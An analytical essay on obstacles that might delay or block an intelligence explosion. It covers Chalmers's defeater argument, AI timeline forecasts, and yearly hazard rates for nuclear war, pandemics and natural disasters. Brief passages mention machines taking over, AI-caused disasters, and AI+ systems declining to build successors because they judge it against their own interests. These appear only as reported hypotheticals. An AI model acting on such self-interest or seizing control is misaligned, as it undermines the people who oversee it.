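# Situational defeaters of an intelligence explosion: catastrophe, resource limits and external prevention

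## The argument and the obstacles it sets aside

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of AI systems creates a more capable one. Much of the debate is about whether a system as clever as its designers could design a cleverer one, and whether this could go on for long. Even if it could, outside circumstances might prevent or delay it. A nuclear war might wreck the industries on which AI depends. Developers might run short of electricity, or of the specialised chips that train and run AI systems. A government might order them to stop. The philosopher David Chalmers calls such circumstances situational defeaters. He argued in 2010 that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", so what his argument implies about the future depends on how likely the defeaters are and how long they would last.

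*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers AI that speeds up research enough to fit a century of technological progress into a few years. An obstacle that delayed or prevented such a period would matter a great deal to anyone planning for it.

### From Good to Chalmers

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and he expected the first such machine before 2000. He added that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough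 to tell them how to control it.

Good's 1965 paper opened with the claim that human survival depended on building the machine early. In a 1998 autobiographical note, which James Barrat quotes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, so he ruled out one defeater, a deliberate halt. Gray (2023), in *The human era is ending*, also saw no chance of a pause, for much the same reason, but added that the conflicts preventing one could lead to a nuclear war that destroys the machines' infrastructure. Neither man says how strong the rivalry would have to be to prevent a pause or to cause such a war.

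Good's 1965 reasoning has no clause for such things. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied one. He rebuilt the reasoning as premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejects it has to say which step fails. ("Singularity" is his word for an intelligence explosion.) He distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

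1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long. He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He chose these spans to be cautious, since many advocates expected much faster progress.

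For premise 1, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also points out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should manage it sooner. Premise 2 rests on the observation that engineers can usually extend their methods, for example by improving a program or refining a learning algorithm. Brain simulation is an exception, because a more faithful copy is no cleverer than the original, but Chalmers expects that simulated brains would help researchers find a method they could extend.

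Premise 3 is Good's step, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation exceeds the last by at least some fixed amount, enough generations will add up to superintelligence. The thesis could be false. If the first generation gains 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above the starting point and there is no explosion. Chalmers regards this thesis as the most crucial assumption in the argument and finds it plausible. He notes that fairly small differences in ability among humans, such as that between Turing and an average person, go with enormous differences in what they design.

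Someone who grants all three premises still has to deal with the phrase attached to each of them.

### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from "manifesting their capacities to create intelligent systems". A war, a ban or a lack of interest could do that.

He decided against defining the word more loosely, as anything that would prevent a singularity. The conclusion would then have been that superintelligence will come unless something stops it, which is nearly trivial because the same is true of almost any event.

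The two definitions give different results in a case like diminishing returns. Suppose an AI+ has all the power and chips it could use, tries for decades to design a better successor, and fails because the task is too hard. Under the loose definition, the difficulty of the task would count as a defeater, so no failure could refute the argument. Under Chalmers's definition it would not, because the system was never prevented from using a capacity it had. It lacked the capacity, so premise 3 would be false. The conclusion is worth having because his narrower definition leaves the argument open to refutation.

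The same distinction underlies Chalmers's list of obstacles. In his analysis, an explosion needs a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming skill, because systems with more of it can build systems with more still. If no such capacity exists, or if its growth dwindles, the obstacle is *structural*. The capacity must also go along with others that people care about, such as the ability to do science or wage war. Programs that became endlessly better at writing programs but at nothing else would face a *correlation* obstacle. Finally, someone or something has to use the capacity. Chalmers calls a failure to do so a *manifestation* obstacle, and these obstacles are the defeaters.

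He divides defeaters using a principle he states in a footnote. If someone has the capacity to do something, is sufficiently motivated, and is in reasonably favourable circumstances, they will do it. So a capable builder that does not build must lack either sufficient motivation or favourable circumstances. Motivational defeaters include people generally losing the desire to build AI as it gets closer. They also include AI+ systems that decline to create successors, perhaps because people designed them that way or because they judge that successors would be against their interests.

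Situational defeaters include disasters and shortages. Chalmers mentions global war, a runaway nanotechnology accident, and disasters caused by AI systems themselves, and says he cannot exclude any of them. He also mentions shortages of energy, money and other social resources, though he thinks foreseeable energy supplies would probably last for many generations of AI+. Either kind of defeater could occur before AI, between AI and AI+, or between AI+ and AI++.

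### Where shortages and bans belong

Two obstacles fit this scheme badly, and both matter a good deal in practice.

A laboratory might have a workable design for AI+ but be unable to get the chips to run it. One could describe it as having the capacity to build AI+ but being in unfavourable circumstances, or as lacking the capacity because it has no chips. Chalmers concedes that the line between the two is blurry and that resource limits might fall on either side, but he says this makes little difference for his purposes.

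How shortages are classified matters more to a forecaster. Someone who accepts that AI could improve itself might assume that this includes having enough electricity and chips to do so, and might leave shortages out of the estimate. It is safer to treat shortages as situational defeaters, since they can stop a builder who knows how to continue but lacks the means.

The other defeater that fits its category poorly is "active prevention", by legal, financial or military means, which Chalmers classes as motivational. A ban involves at least two parties. The government that imposes it wants the work to stop, but the company subject to it may badly want to continue. For that company, a ban works much like a power cut, because it stops work the company is able and willing to do. Chalmers's classification makes sense if one treats humanity as a single agent that decides a singularity would be bad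 and holds back.

Chalmers considers the objection that a single AI+ that greatly values creating greater AI+ would be enough to overcome every motivational defeater. He answers that, unless this system came first, other AI+ systems might control it and stop it from doing so. But the controlled system would still be motivated, and the obstacle would be the other systems. *The Singularity: A Reply*, his later response to 26 commentaries on the article, describes motivational defeaters as disinterest or a decision not to create successor systems, and situational defeaters as catastrophes and resource limitations. Neither description includes prevention by someone else.

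From here on, external prevention counts as a situational defeater, because it is an outside circumstance for the builder it stops. A developer that loses interest, or stops purely out of its own conviction, remains a motivational case. Some cases will fall awkwardly between the two, such as a company that stops because it expects a ban next month.

### What a defeater does to the argument

Chalmers's argument concludes that if no defeater occurs, superintelligence will come before too long. A nuclear war that destroyed the world's chip factories would not make this conditional false, because the conditional only describes what would happen without such a war. But we could no longer infer from it that superintelligence will come, because a defeater would have occurred.

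It also does not follow that superintelligence will never come, because survivors might rebuild the factories and resume the work. That conclusion requires a separate premise about how long the obstacle lasts.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who commented on the article, objected that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. If machine intelligence improves that way, premise 3 is false and the argument fails even without a catastrophe or shortage. A catastrophe or shortage that stopped progress would leave the argument's condition unmet without refuting the argument. Chalmers answered that his definitions require each step to be of at least a fixed size. He accepted that one can still doubt whether steps of that size will always be possible, and he admitted that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible.

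The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested, among other things, that humanity may destroy itself first. Chalmers replied that he was happy enough with the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity absent defeaters. That reply fully defends the argument, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether the explosion will happen, because the argument leaves open whether a defeater such as self-destruction will occur.

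To see how much can depend on that part, suppose someone is certain that superintelligence will arrive if no defeater occurs, and puts the chance of a defeater at 40%. They can then infer that the chance of superintelligence is at least 60%. It could be higher, because superintelligence might still arrive once the obstacle has passed. If they raise the 40% to 90%, they can infer only that the chance is at least 10%, although they have not changed their mind about any premise.

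### Chalmers's ranking

Chalmers ranks the obstacles but gives no probabilities of his own. He is inclined to think that manifestation obstacles are the most serious of the three kinds, and he thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. He also finds it far from obvious that there will be any defeaters. In the later reply he shifts the emphasis somewhat toward structural matters, because he suspects that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis.

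Chalmers counted prevention as motivational, which places it in the group he ranked first, so his ranking doesn't imply that halts imposed from outside are unlikely. His remarks on prevention don't amount to an estimate of its likelihood. He called it "entirely possible", though he doubted that it could succeed indefinitely. He also reports that cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, agreed in a discussion with him that their government would not try to prevent AI, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to develop it first.

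If prevention is counted as a situational defeater, we can't tell from his ranking which kind of defeater he would have thought more likely. The ranking does support the narrower claim that he thought disasters and shortages less likely to stop an explosion than unwillingness and prohibition taken together. He offered the ranking as a personal opinion. He also wrote that considerations internal to artificial intelligence cannot exclude defeaters, and that one would have to argue about their likelihood on other grounds. Those grounds include the record of wars and pandemics, the supply of power and chips, and the behaviour of governments.

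## Choosing the stage, the time window and the length of delay

To estimate whether an obstacle such as war will stop an intelligence explosion, a forecaster first has to specify the stage at which it strikes, the period in which it could strike, and how long a delay it must cause to count. Otherwise, two people who agree about how often wars happen could still disagree about whether one will stop the explosion, because one person is thinking of the next three years and the other of the next three centuries, or because only one of them counts a five-year delay as stopping it.

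### The stage at which an obstacle strikes

Before AI, people have to deal with a shortage by themselves, and a shortage of chips lasts until they have built more factories. At the later stages, between AI and AI+ and between AI+ and AI++, the machines can help people deal with shortages.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, has tried to allow for this help because its model leaves out what AI could contribute to designing and producing chips. In the group's August 2026 update, the forecaster Brendan Halstead wrote that including this contribution would make it "quite unlikely" for AI to need more than five years to get from automating coding to matching top experts at virtually every cognitive task. He therefore gave each simulation an equal chance of capping that period at two, five or ten years, or not capping it at all. He also set a minimum of six months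 in a quarter of the simulations, in case some steps can only happen one after another.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the slower course that sceptics expect. A lack of compute limits AI, and the time it takes to build factories limits what AI can do for the economy. Over decades, AI still gradually automates more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the gains to become a little more intelligent. On this account, a shortage slows the explosion without ending it. However, an AI+ can't do much to relieve a chip shortage if it lacks the chips to run at scale.

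Disasters may become more likely at the later stages. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, expected the risk of war to rise substantially once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, because a rival state could lose its export markets and military power. They also expected engineered pandemics to become more likely and natural ones less likely. Astral Codex Ten compares the situation with the early nuclear age and suggests that a country about to reach superintelligence three months after its rival might attack the rival's data centres, though the same fear might lead the two to make a deal. These arguments are based on incentives, and nobody has observed the situation they describe, but they give a reason not to apply a historical rate of war to the later stages unchanged.

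### From a yearly risk to a chance over the whole window

The window is the period from now until the explosion would otherwise happen. An obstacle must occur within this period to affect the explosion. The hazard rate, *h*, is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet.

If *h* is the same every year, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − *h*. The chance of getting through two years is (1 − *h*) × (1 − *h*), and the chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*. The event either happens at some point in those years or does not, so the chance that it happens is

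*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

At a hazard rate of 1% a year and a window of five years, this is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. The same calculation gives the other figures below. The rates are illustrative, not estimates for any particular disaster.

| Hazard rate per year | 5 years | 20 years | 100 years | 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% | over 99.9% |

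Chalmers's cautious time limit for AI, "within centuries", leaves plenty of time for disasters. If the chance of a disaster is 1% a year, one is very likely within 300 years and unlikely within five, although the annual risk is the same. But Chalmers meant three centuries as an outer limit. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

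Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the same arithmetic for economic depressions. They supposed that a severe depression happens once every 200 years, a hazard rate of 0.5% a year, which gives a chance of about 10% over 20 years. They then guessed that a depression would have a 50% chance of delaying AGI past their deadline of 2043, so the chance of such a delay was 5%. The formula gives only the probability that an event happens, so the probability that it then stops anything has to be estimated separately.

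The formula also assumes a constant hazard rate, which the arguments about later stages call into question. If the rate changes, the overall chance of avoiding a disaster is the product of the chances for each stage. Suppose that AI is five years away, that superintelligence follows three and a half years later, and that the yearly risk of a disaster rises from 1% to 5% once AI exists. The chance of a disaster is then 1 − (0.99^5 × 0.95^3.5), or about 21%, with most of the risk in the shorter second stage. If the yearly risk had stayed at 1%, the chance would have been about 8%.

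### How long the window is

Forecasts of the window run from about a year to several decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

The shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, gives two members' forecasts for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought there was a 50% chance of this having happened, was mid-2028. Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

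In November the group moved its forecasts much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the developer Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

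The estimate was imprecise and concerned a single company. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of AI causing such a large speed-up by November. Since one piece of evidence shortened the window this much, new evidence could lengthen it again. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting.

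The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the longest timeline of the current forecasts. The institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) in April and May 2026, before METR's estimate appeared. Its demanding standard for AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

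Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, falls in between. In August 2025, its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of July 2032, with half of the forecast probability between November 2027 and December 2041. A copy saved by the Longterm Wiki in March 2026 shows a median of September 2032. To qualify, a single software system must meet several criteria, one of which is to be able to reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces this criterion.

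The last column below gives the chance that an event with a hazard rate of 1% happens between the end of 2026 and each median.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Chance of a 1%-a-year event first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | 1.5% |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2030 | 3.5% |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | General AI system | September 2032 | 6% |
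| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 | 19% |
| Experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 | 21% |

None of these milestones is AI++, so the full window is longer. An automated coder might not count as AI in Chalmers's sense, since it only needs to be good at one kind of work. There is less evidence about the remaining stretch. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in a copy from February 2025, lists an estimate of about 42 months between a weak form of AGI and the first superintelligent AI. At a risk of 1% a year, that would add about 3.5 percentage points to the total. Chalmers allowed decades for each of his last two steps.

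A median forecast is too uncertain to treat as a date. The AI Futures Project has corrected newspapers that reported its forecasts as confident predictions, and wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that it cannot confidently predict a specific year. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, found none of them especially reliable.

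Calculating the risk for several possible windows and averaging the results is better than calculating it once for the average window. Suppose windows of five years and 100 years are equally likely. At 1% a year the risks are 5% and 63%, which average to 34%. Using the average window of 52.5 years gives 41%, which is too high. The risk grows more slowly as the window lengthens, because each extra year adds risk only if the event hasn't already happened.

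### Forecasts that already include the obstacles

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of superintelligence by 2040 if nobody halts the work, and someone else puts the chance of a halt that would prevent it at 10%. The 60% is a conditional forecast, meaning it holds only if nobody halts the work. The unconditional forecast, which allows for a halt, is 60% × 90%, or 54%. If the forecaster had already allowed for the halt and announced 54%, multiplying by 90% again would count the halt twice and give about 49%.

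Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so anyone who uses it should allow for halts separately. The group's earlier forecasts are harder to use because it is unclear how far the April medians for an automated coder already allow for halts. In August 2026 the group acknowledged that its supplementary materials had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its forecasters were explicitly assuming the opposite. Since then it has forecast what will happen if progress is as fast as is technically feasible.

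Even a clearly stated condition on a forecast may cover one obstacle and not another. The AI Futures Project's model takes trends in compute as an input, so its dates already include any slowdown in chip supply that the project's members expect. Only a worse shortage requires a further adjustment. War is harder to classify, because assuming that development goes "as fast as is technically feasible" seems to rule it out, while assuming no deliberate slowdown does not.

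The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus ask what will actually happen, so a respondent who expects a war or a ban should already have given a later date or a lower probability. However, the institute's expert median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. It includes futures in which something delays AGI, but leaves out those in which something blocks it for the rest of the century. Counting the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive by then moves the median to roughly 2058.

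Some forecasters list the obstacles they have allowed for. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts about when computer systems capable of subjective experience will exist. The median answer was a 50% chance by 2050, and the experts' reasons included regulation and the risk of "preemptive catastrophe". Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034 and lists a worldwide compute bottleneck around 2028 among the reasons it might come later. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%. They reached that figure partly by multiplying together the chances of avoiding five obstacles: regulation, delay on AI's own advice, war, pandemics and economic depression. Without those five factors, their estimate would be about 1%.

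A conditional forecast also may not measure the effect of its condition. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this as a known flaw of such forecasts, since people usually want to know what an event would cause. Governments are more likely to halt AI when it looks powerful and close. If they never do, that may be because progress was disappointing, so superintelligence could come later in futures without a halt than in those where a halt interrupted rapid progress. Estimating the effect of a halt therefore requires asking what would have happened in the same future without it.

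### What counts as stopping the explosion

An obstacle can slow the explosion's growth, delay it by years, or block it permanently, and only a permanent block means that superintelligence never comes. A power shortage might make each generation of AI take two years to build instead of one. A war might halt all work for ten years, after which it resumes at its old pace.

Whether a slowdown or a delay defeats Chalmers's claim depends on his time limits. If AI++ would have followed AI+ after two years and a shortage makes it take 15, his third premise is still true, because he allowed decades for that step. For someone preparing for 2030, those 13 years may matter more than anything else in the forecast. An estimate should therefore specify a deadline or a length of delay, such as "a delay of at least ten years". A delay also leaves more time for some other disaster to occur first. If the risk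 of one is 1% a year, ten more years add up to a chance of nearly 10%.

Any proposed obstacle can then be put to the same test:

1. Does it occur within the window?
2. Does it reach every builder capable of continuing?
3. Does it last, or keep recurring, for as long as someone could otherwise resume the work?

If the answer to the first question is no, the obstacle comes too late to matter. An obstacle that occurs in time but misses some capable builders delays the explosion by at most roughly the time they need to catch up. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that the best Chinese models were about seven months behind the leading ones, so an obstacle that stopped only American companies might cause a delay of little more than that, if Chinese developers kept up their pace without American work to learn from. An obstacle that affects every builder and then passes causes a delay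 that includes the time they need to recover. To block the explosion, an obstacle must also meet the third condition, the persistence requirement.

A power shortage that closes every large data centre in one country for three years, starting next year, would occur within a five-year window. If developers abroad have the chips and the knowledge to continue, the shortage fails on the second question, and the explosion may come almost as soon as it would have without the shortage. If the shortage were worldwide, it would fail only on the third question, and the explosion would come at least three years late.

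## How likely nuclear war, pandemics and other disasters are to come first

Chalmers thought that a disaster might prevent an intelligence explosion. Prinz, one of his commentators, thought that Chalmers's reasoning made such a disaster predictable. *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (Prinz, 2013) gives two arguments that humanity will probably be destroyed before it builds superintelligence.

The first relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. If civilisations tend to reach superintelligence, superintelligent beings will probably run a great many simulations of minds like ours, and simulated people will far outnumber unsimulated ones. So we are probably simulated, and a singularity has already happened among the beings who created us. Prinz suggests that our creators would see an AI++ as a threat and would destroy us before we could build one. He finds Chalmers's reasoning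 problematic anyway, so the argument is mainly a problem for people who accept that reasoning.

Chalmers, who has some sympathy with the simulation argument, replied in 2012 that our creators may not be watching. Scientists often leave a simulation running overnight and look only at the statistics it produces, and superintelligent beings might run millions of universes in this way. Chalmers thought the danger of something leaking out of a simulation is greatest when someone observes it, so creators who did not look and took some precautions would have little reason to destroy us.

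This reply shows that our destruction is not predictable, although, like Prinz's argument, it rests on a guess about how such beings would behave. The exchange is of little use to forecasters because it doesn't imply a probability for any particular year.

Prinz's second argument is that humanity may destroy itself by ordinary means, such as disease, environmental damage or weapons, before an intelligence explosion. Chalmers answered "Perhaps so, perhaps not", and relied on his conditional conclusion. To assess Prinz's argument, we need to estimate how likely these disasters are to happen first.

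### Where a yearly rate comes from

The historical record is a reasonably good guide to how likely pandemics are. Since 1900, two fast-moving pandemics, the 1918 influenza and COVID-19, have each killed more than ten million people, counting all deaths above the normal level. That is a rate of about 1.6% a year.

It works much less well for nuclear war. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the risk had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for those 81 years would have been 44%. If it had been 0.1%, the chance would have been 92%. Neither rate makes the outcome surprising, so we can't use the record to choose between them. We can only say that a rate of 3% or more looks too high, since the chance of 81 years without nuclear war would then have been at most 8%.

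Near misses provide a little more evidence. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A forecaster could estimate the risk of war by multiplying the yearly number of such incidents by the chance that one of them leads to war. Suppose there were five serious incidents in 80 years. The risk would be about 0.06% a year if each had a 1% chance of starting a war, and 1.25% if each had a 20% chance. Historians can count the incidents they know of, but nobody can observe how close each one came to war, so most of the uncertainty is in guessing that chance. Near misses are more useful for identifying how a war might start. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a 2022 report on nuclear risk, reported that forecasters thought an accident or a false alarm was the most likely route to nuclear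 escalation.

Another approach is to ask specialists for their probabilities. They know things that outsiders don't, but most have little practice at estimating the probability of rare events, and people who consider a danger serious are probably more likely to make a career of studying it. The samples can also be tiny. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) lists several earlier surveys. Eleven nuclear experts surveyed in 1997 gave a median probability of 29% that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 50 years, or about 0.7% a year. In 2005, 79 experts on proliferation and national security gave a median of 20% for a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2% a year. No attack happened in those ten years, which is consistent with a 20% forecast.

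Forecasting tournaments are meant to improve on surveys by rewarding accuracy and making people defend their numbers. The largest on this subject is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups of either superforecasters or experts, and typically spent dozens of hours on the work. It treats the results as the gold standard for estimating future biological catastrophes, but acknowledges that superforecasters and experts disagreed substantially.

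The track records of superforecasters and experts don't settle their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. Taken individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The participants who did best on these short-term questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks than the rest. So where superforecasters give a much lower probability of disaster than experts, we shouldn't assume they are right because they are better forecasters in general. As Williams and colleagues point out, most of the evidence for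 superforecasters' skill comes from questions about the next one to six months.

### Nuclear war

Forecasters in the XPT estimated how likely nuclear weapons were to reduce the human population by at least 10%, or about 800 million people. The median estimate from 88 superforecasters was 0.5% by the end of 2030, 1.8% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. Nuclear experts gave 1%, 3.4% and 8%, but there were only 12 of them.

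The institute's later study of nuclear risk used a larger group of specialists and a lower threshold for deaths. Williams and colleagues surveyed 110 experts, most with at least five years' experience relevant to nuclear weapons policy, and 41 superforecasters. They defined a nuclear catastrophe as one or more incidents in which nuclear weapons kill more than ten million people within five years, and asked for the probability of one by 2045. The experts' median was 5%, the superforecasters' was 1%, and a sample of the American public gave 10%.

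Participants answered in the spring of 2024, so the forecasts cover about 21 years. To convert the experts' 5% into a yearly rate, we need the hazard rate *h* that leaves a 95% chance of getting through all 21 years:

(1 − *h*)^21 = 0.95, so *h* = 1 − 0.95^(1/21), or about 0.24% a year

The same calculation turns the superforecasters' 1% into about 0.05% a year.

That second figure looks odd beside the XPT, where superforecasters gave a yearly rate of 0.05% to 0.06% for a war that kills 800 million people. Two years later, a different group of superforecasters gave about the same rate for a war that kills ten million. The lower threshold includes every war that meets the higher one and many more, so its rate should be clearly higher. The differences in membership and timing might explain some of the discrepancy, but it still suggests we shouldn't trust such small probabilities to within a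 factor of two or three.

An estimate made in late 2026 also needs to update the 2024 forecasts. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, the abstract of a seminar on what appears to be the same survey, mentions renewed hostility between India and Pakistan but gives the same medians of 5% and 1%. One way to update the forecasts is to use the participants' answers about particular events. The median participant thought that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The median expert thought that Iran acquiring nuclear weapons would increase the risk by half, and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. If Russia and NATO were fighting, the experts' rate would rise from 0.24% to about 0.7% a year. Multiplying several of these factors together would be unwise, because the participants judged each event separately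 and one event may make another more likely.

The forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%. They thought this was similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War.

### Pandemics

*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both superforecasters and experts in the XPT considered man-made biological risks less likely than either nuclear weapons or AI to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. They gave these answers in 2022, before most people had used a capable chatbot.

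*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (July 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on how much large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, might raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The median expert put the baseline risk of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if LLMs gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. These forecasts were for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The experts also thought that safeguards could bring the risk back close to the baseline. How these estimates apply today therefore depends on whether current models have these abilities and how well their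 safeguards work.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar result by a different method. Its model combines historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events to estimate the risk that a single attacker causes an epidemic. If AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the estimated yearly risk would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This isn't fully independent support for the experts' 1.5%, because expert judgement is one of the model's inputs.

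In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, 77 people predicted the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help people with practical laboratory work, and many overestimated the help. Of the 65 who answered a follow-up survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median probability of such an outbreak had been 0.3% before they learned the results, but a quarter of them had given 0.005% or less and another quarter 1% or more. A single trial also can't show how much later models will help.

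The table applies the nuclear and epidemic rates to two windows. Five years roughly fits the shorter forecasts of when AI will arrive. Thirty years allows for AGI around 2050, followed by several years of further progress.

| Event and forecasters | Yearly rate | 5 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million, superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million, experts | 0.24% | 1.2% | 7% |
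| Human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000, experts' baseline | 0.3% | 1.5% | 9% |
| The same epidemic if AI has the specified abilities, experts | 1.5% | 7% | 36% |

The 36% is the least reliable figure here because it comes from applying a conditional forecast for 2028 to every year for three decades, during which vaccines, screening and the attackers' tools would all change.

### Eruptions, asteroids and solar storms

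Natural disasters have a longer record, and most of them are too rare to matter in either window. Geological evidence suggests that the largest volcanic eruptions, which eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, happen very roughly once every 17,000 years. That is 0.006% a year, or about 0.2% over 30 years. Eruptions the size of Tambora in 1815, which cooled the northern hemisphere enough to ruin harvests the following year, happen once or twice every thousand years. An asteroid at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, or 0.0002% a year. The current risk is lower, because astronomers have found most asteroids of this size and none of those is on course to hit in the coming century.

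Severe solar storms are more likely. In 1859 the Carrington event, the strongest storm on record, disrupted telegraph systems across Europe and North America. Estimates of the chance of another storm that strong range from about 0.05% to a little over 1% a year. At 1% a year, the chance would be 5% within five years and 26% within 30. Such a storm would threaten AI mainly by damaging electricity grids, and it might kill very few people directly.

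### Which disasters would stop AI work

Most disasters that qualify as catastrophes in a survey would not stop AI work, so adding up the probabilities of all these disasters would overstate the chance that one stops the explosion. The COVID-19 pandemic killed over a hundred times as many people as the 100,000 in the biorisk study's definition. During the pandemic's first year, OpenAI published GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, and DeepMind made its breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins.

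A typical epidemic in these estimates may kill far fewer people than COVID-19 did. The bioterrorism model equates the rise in yearly risk from 0.15% to 1.0% with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which works out to about 1.4 million deaths for an average epidemic (12,000 divided by 0.85%). The epidemics that matter here are the few that could be much worse than average.

Forecasters choose thresholds for their own purposes. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked XPT participants about a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people, which need not interrupt AI development anywhere. At the other extreme, some studies count only disasters from which humanity never recovers. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom separates these "terminal" risks from endurable ones, which include major recessions, moderate global warming and a world war fought with conventional weapons. Counting only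 terminal risks would leave out a conventional world war, which could stop AI development for years without threatening humanity's survival. Moderate warming, however, would do its damage too slowly to stop AI work within a five-year window.

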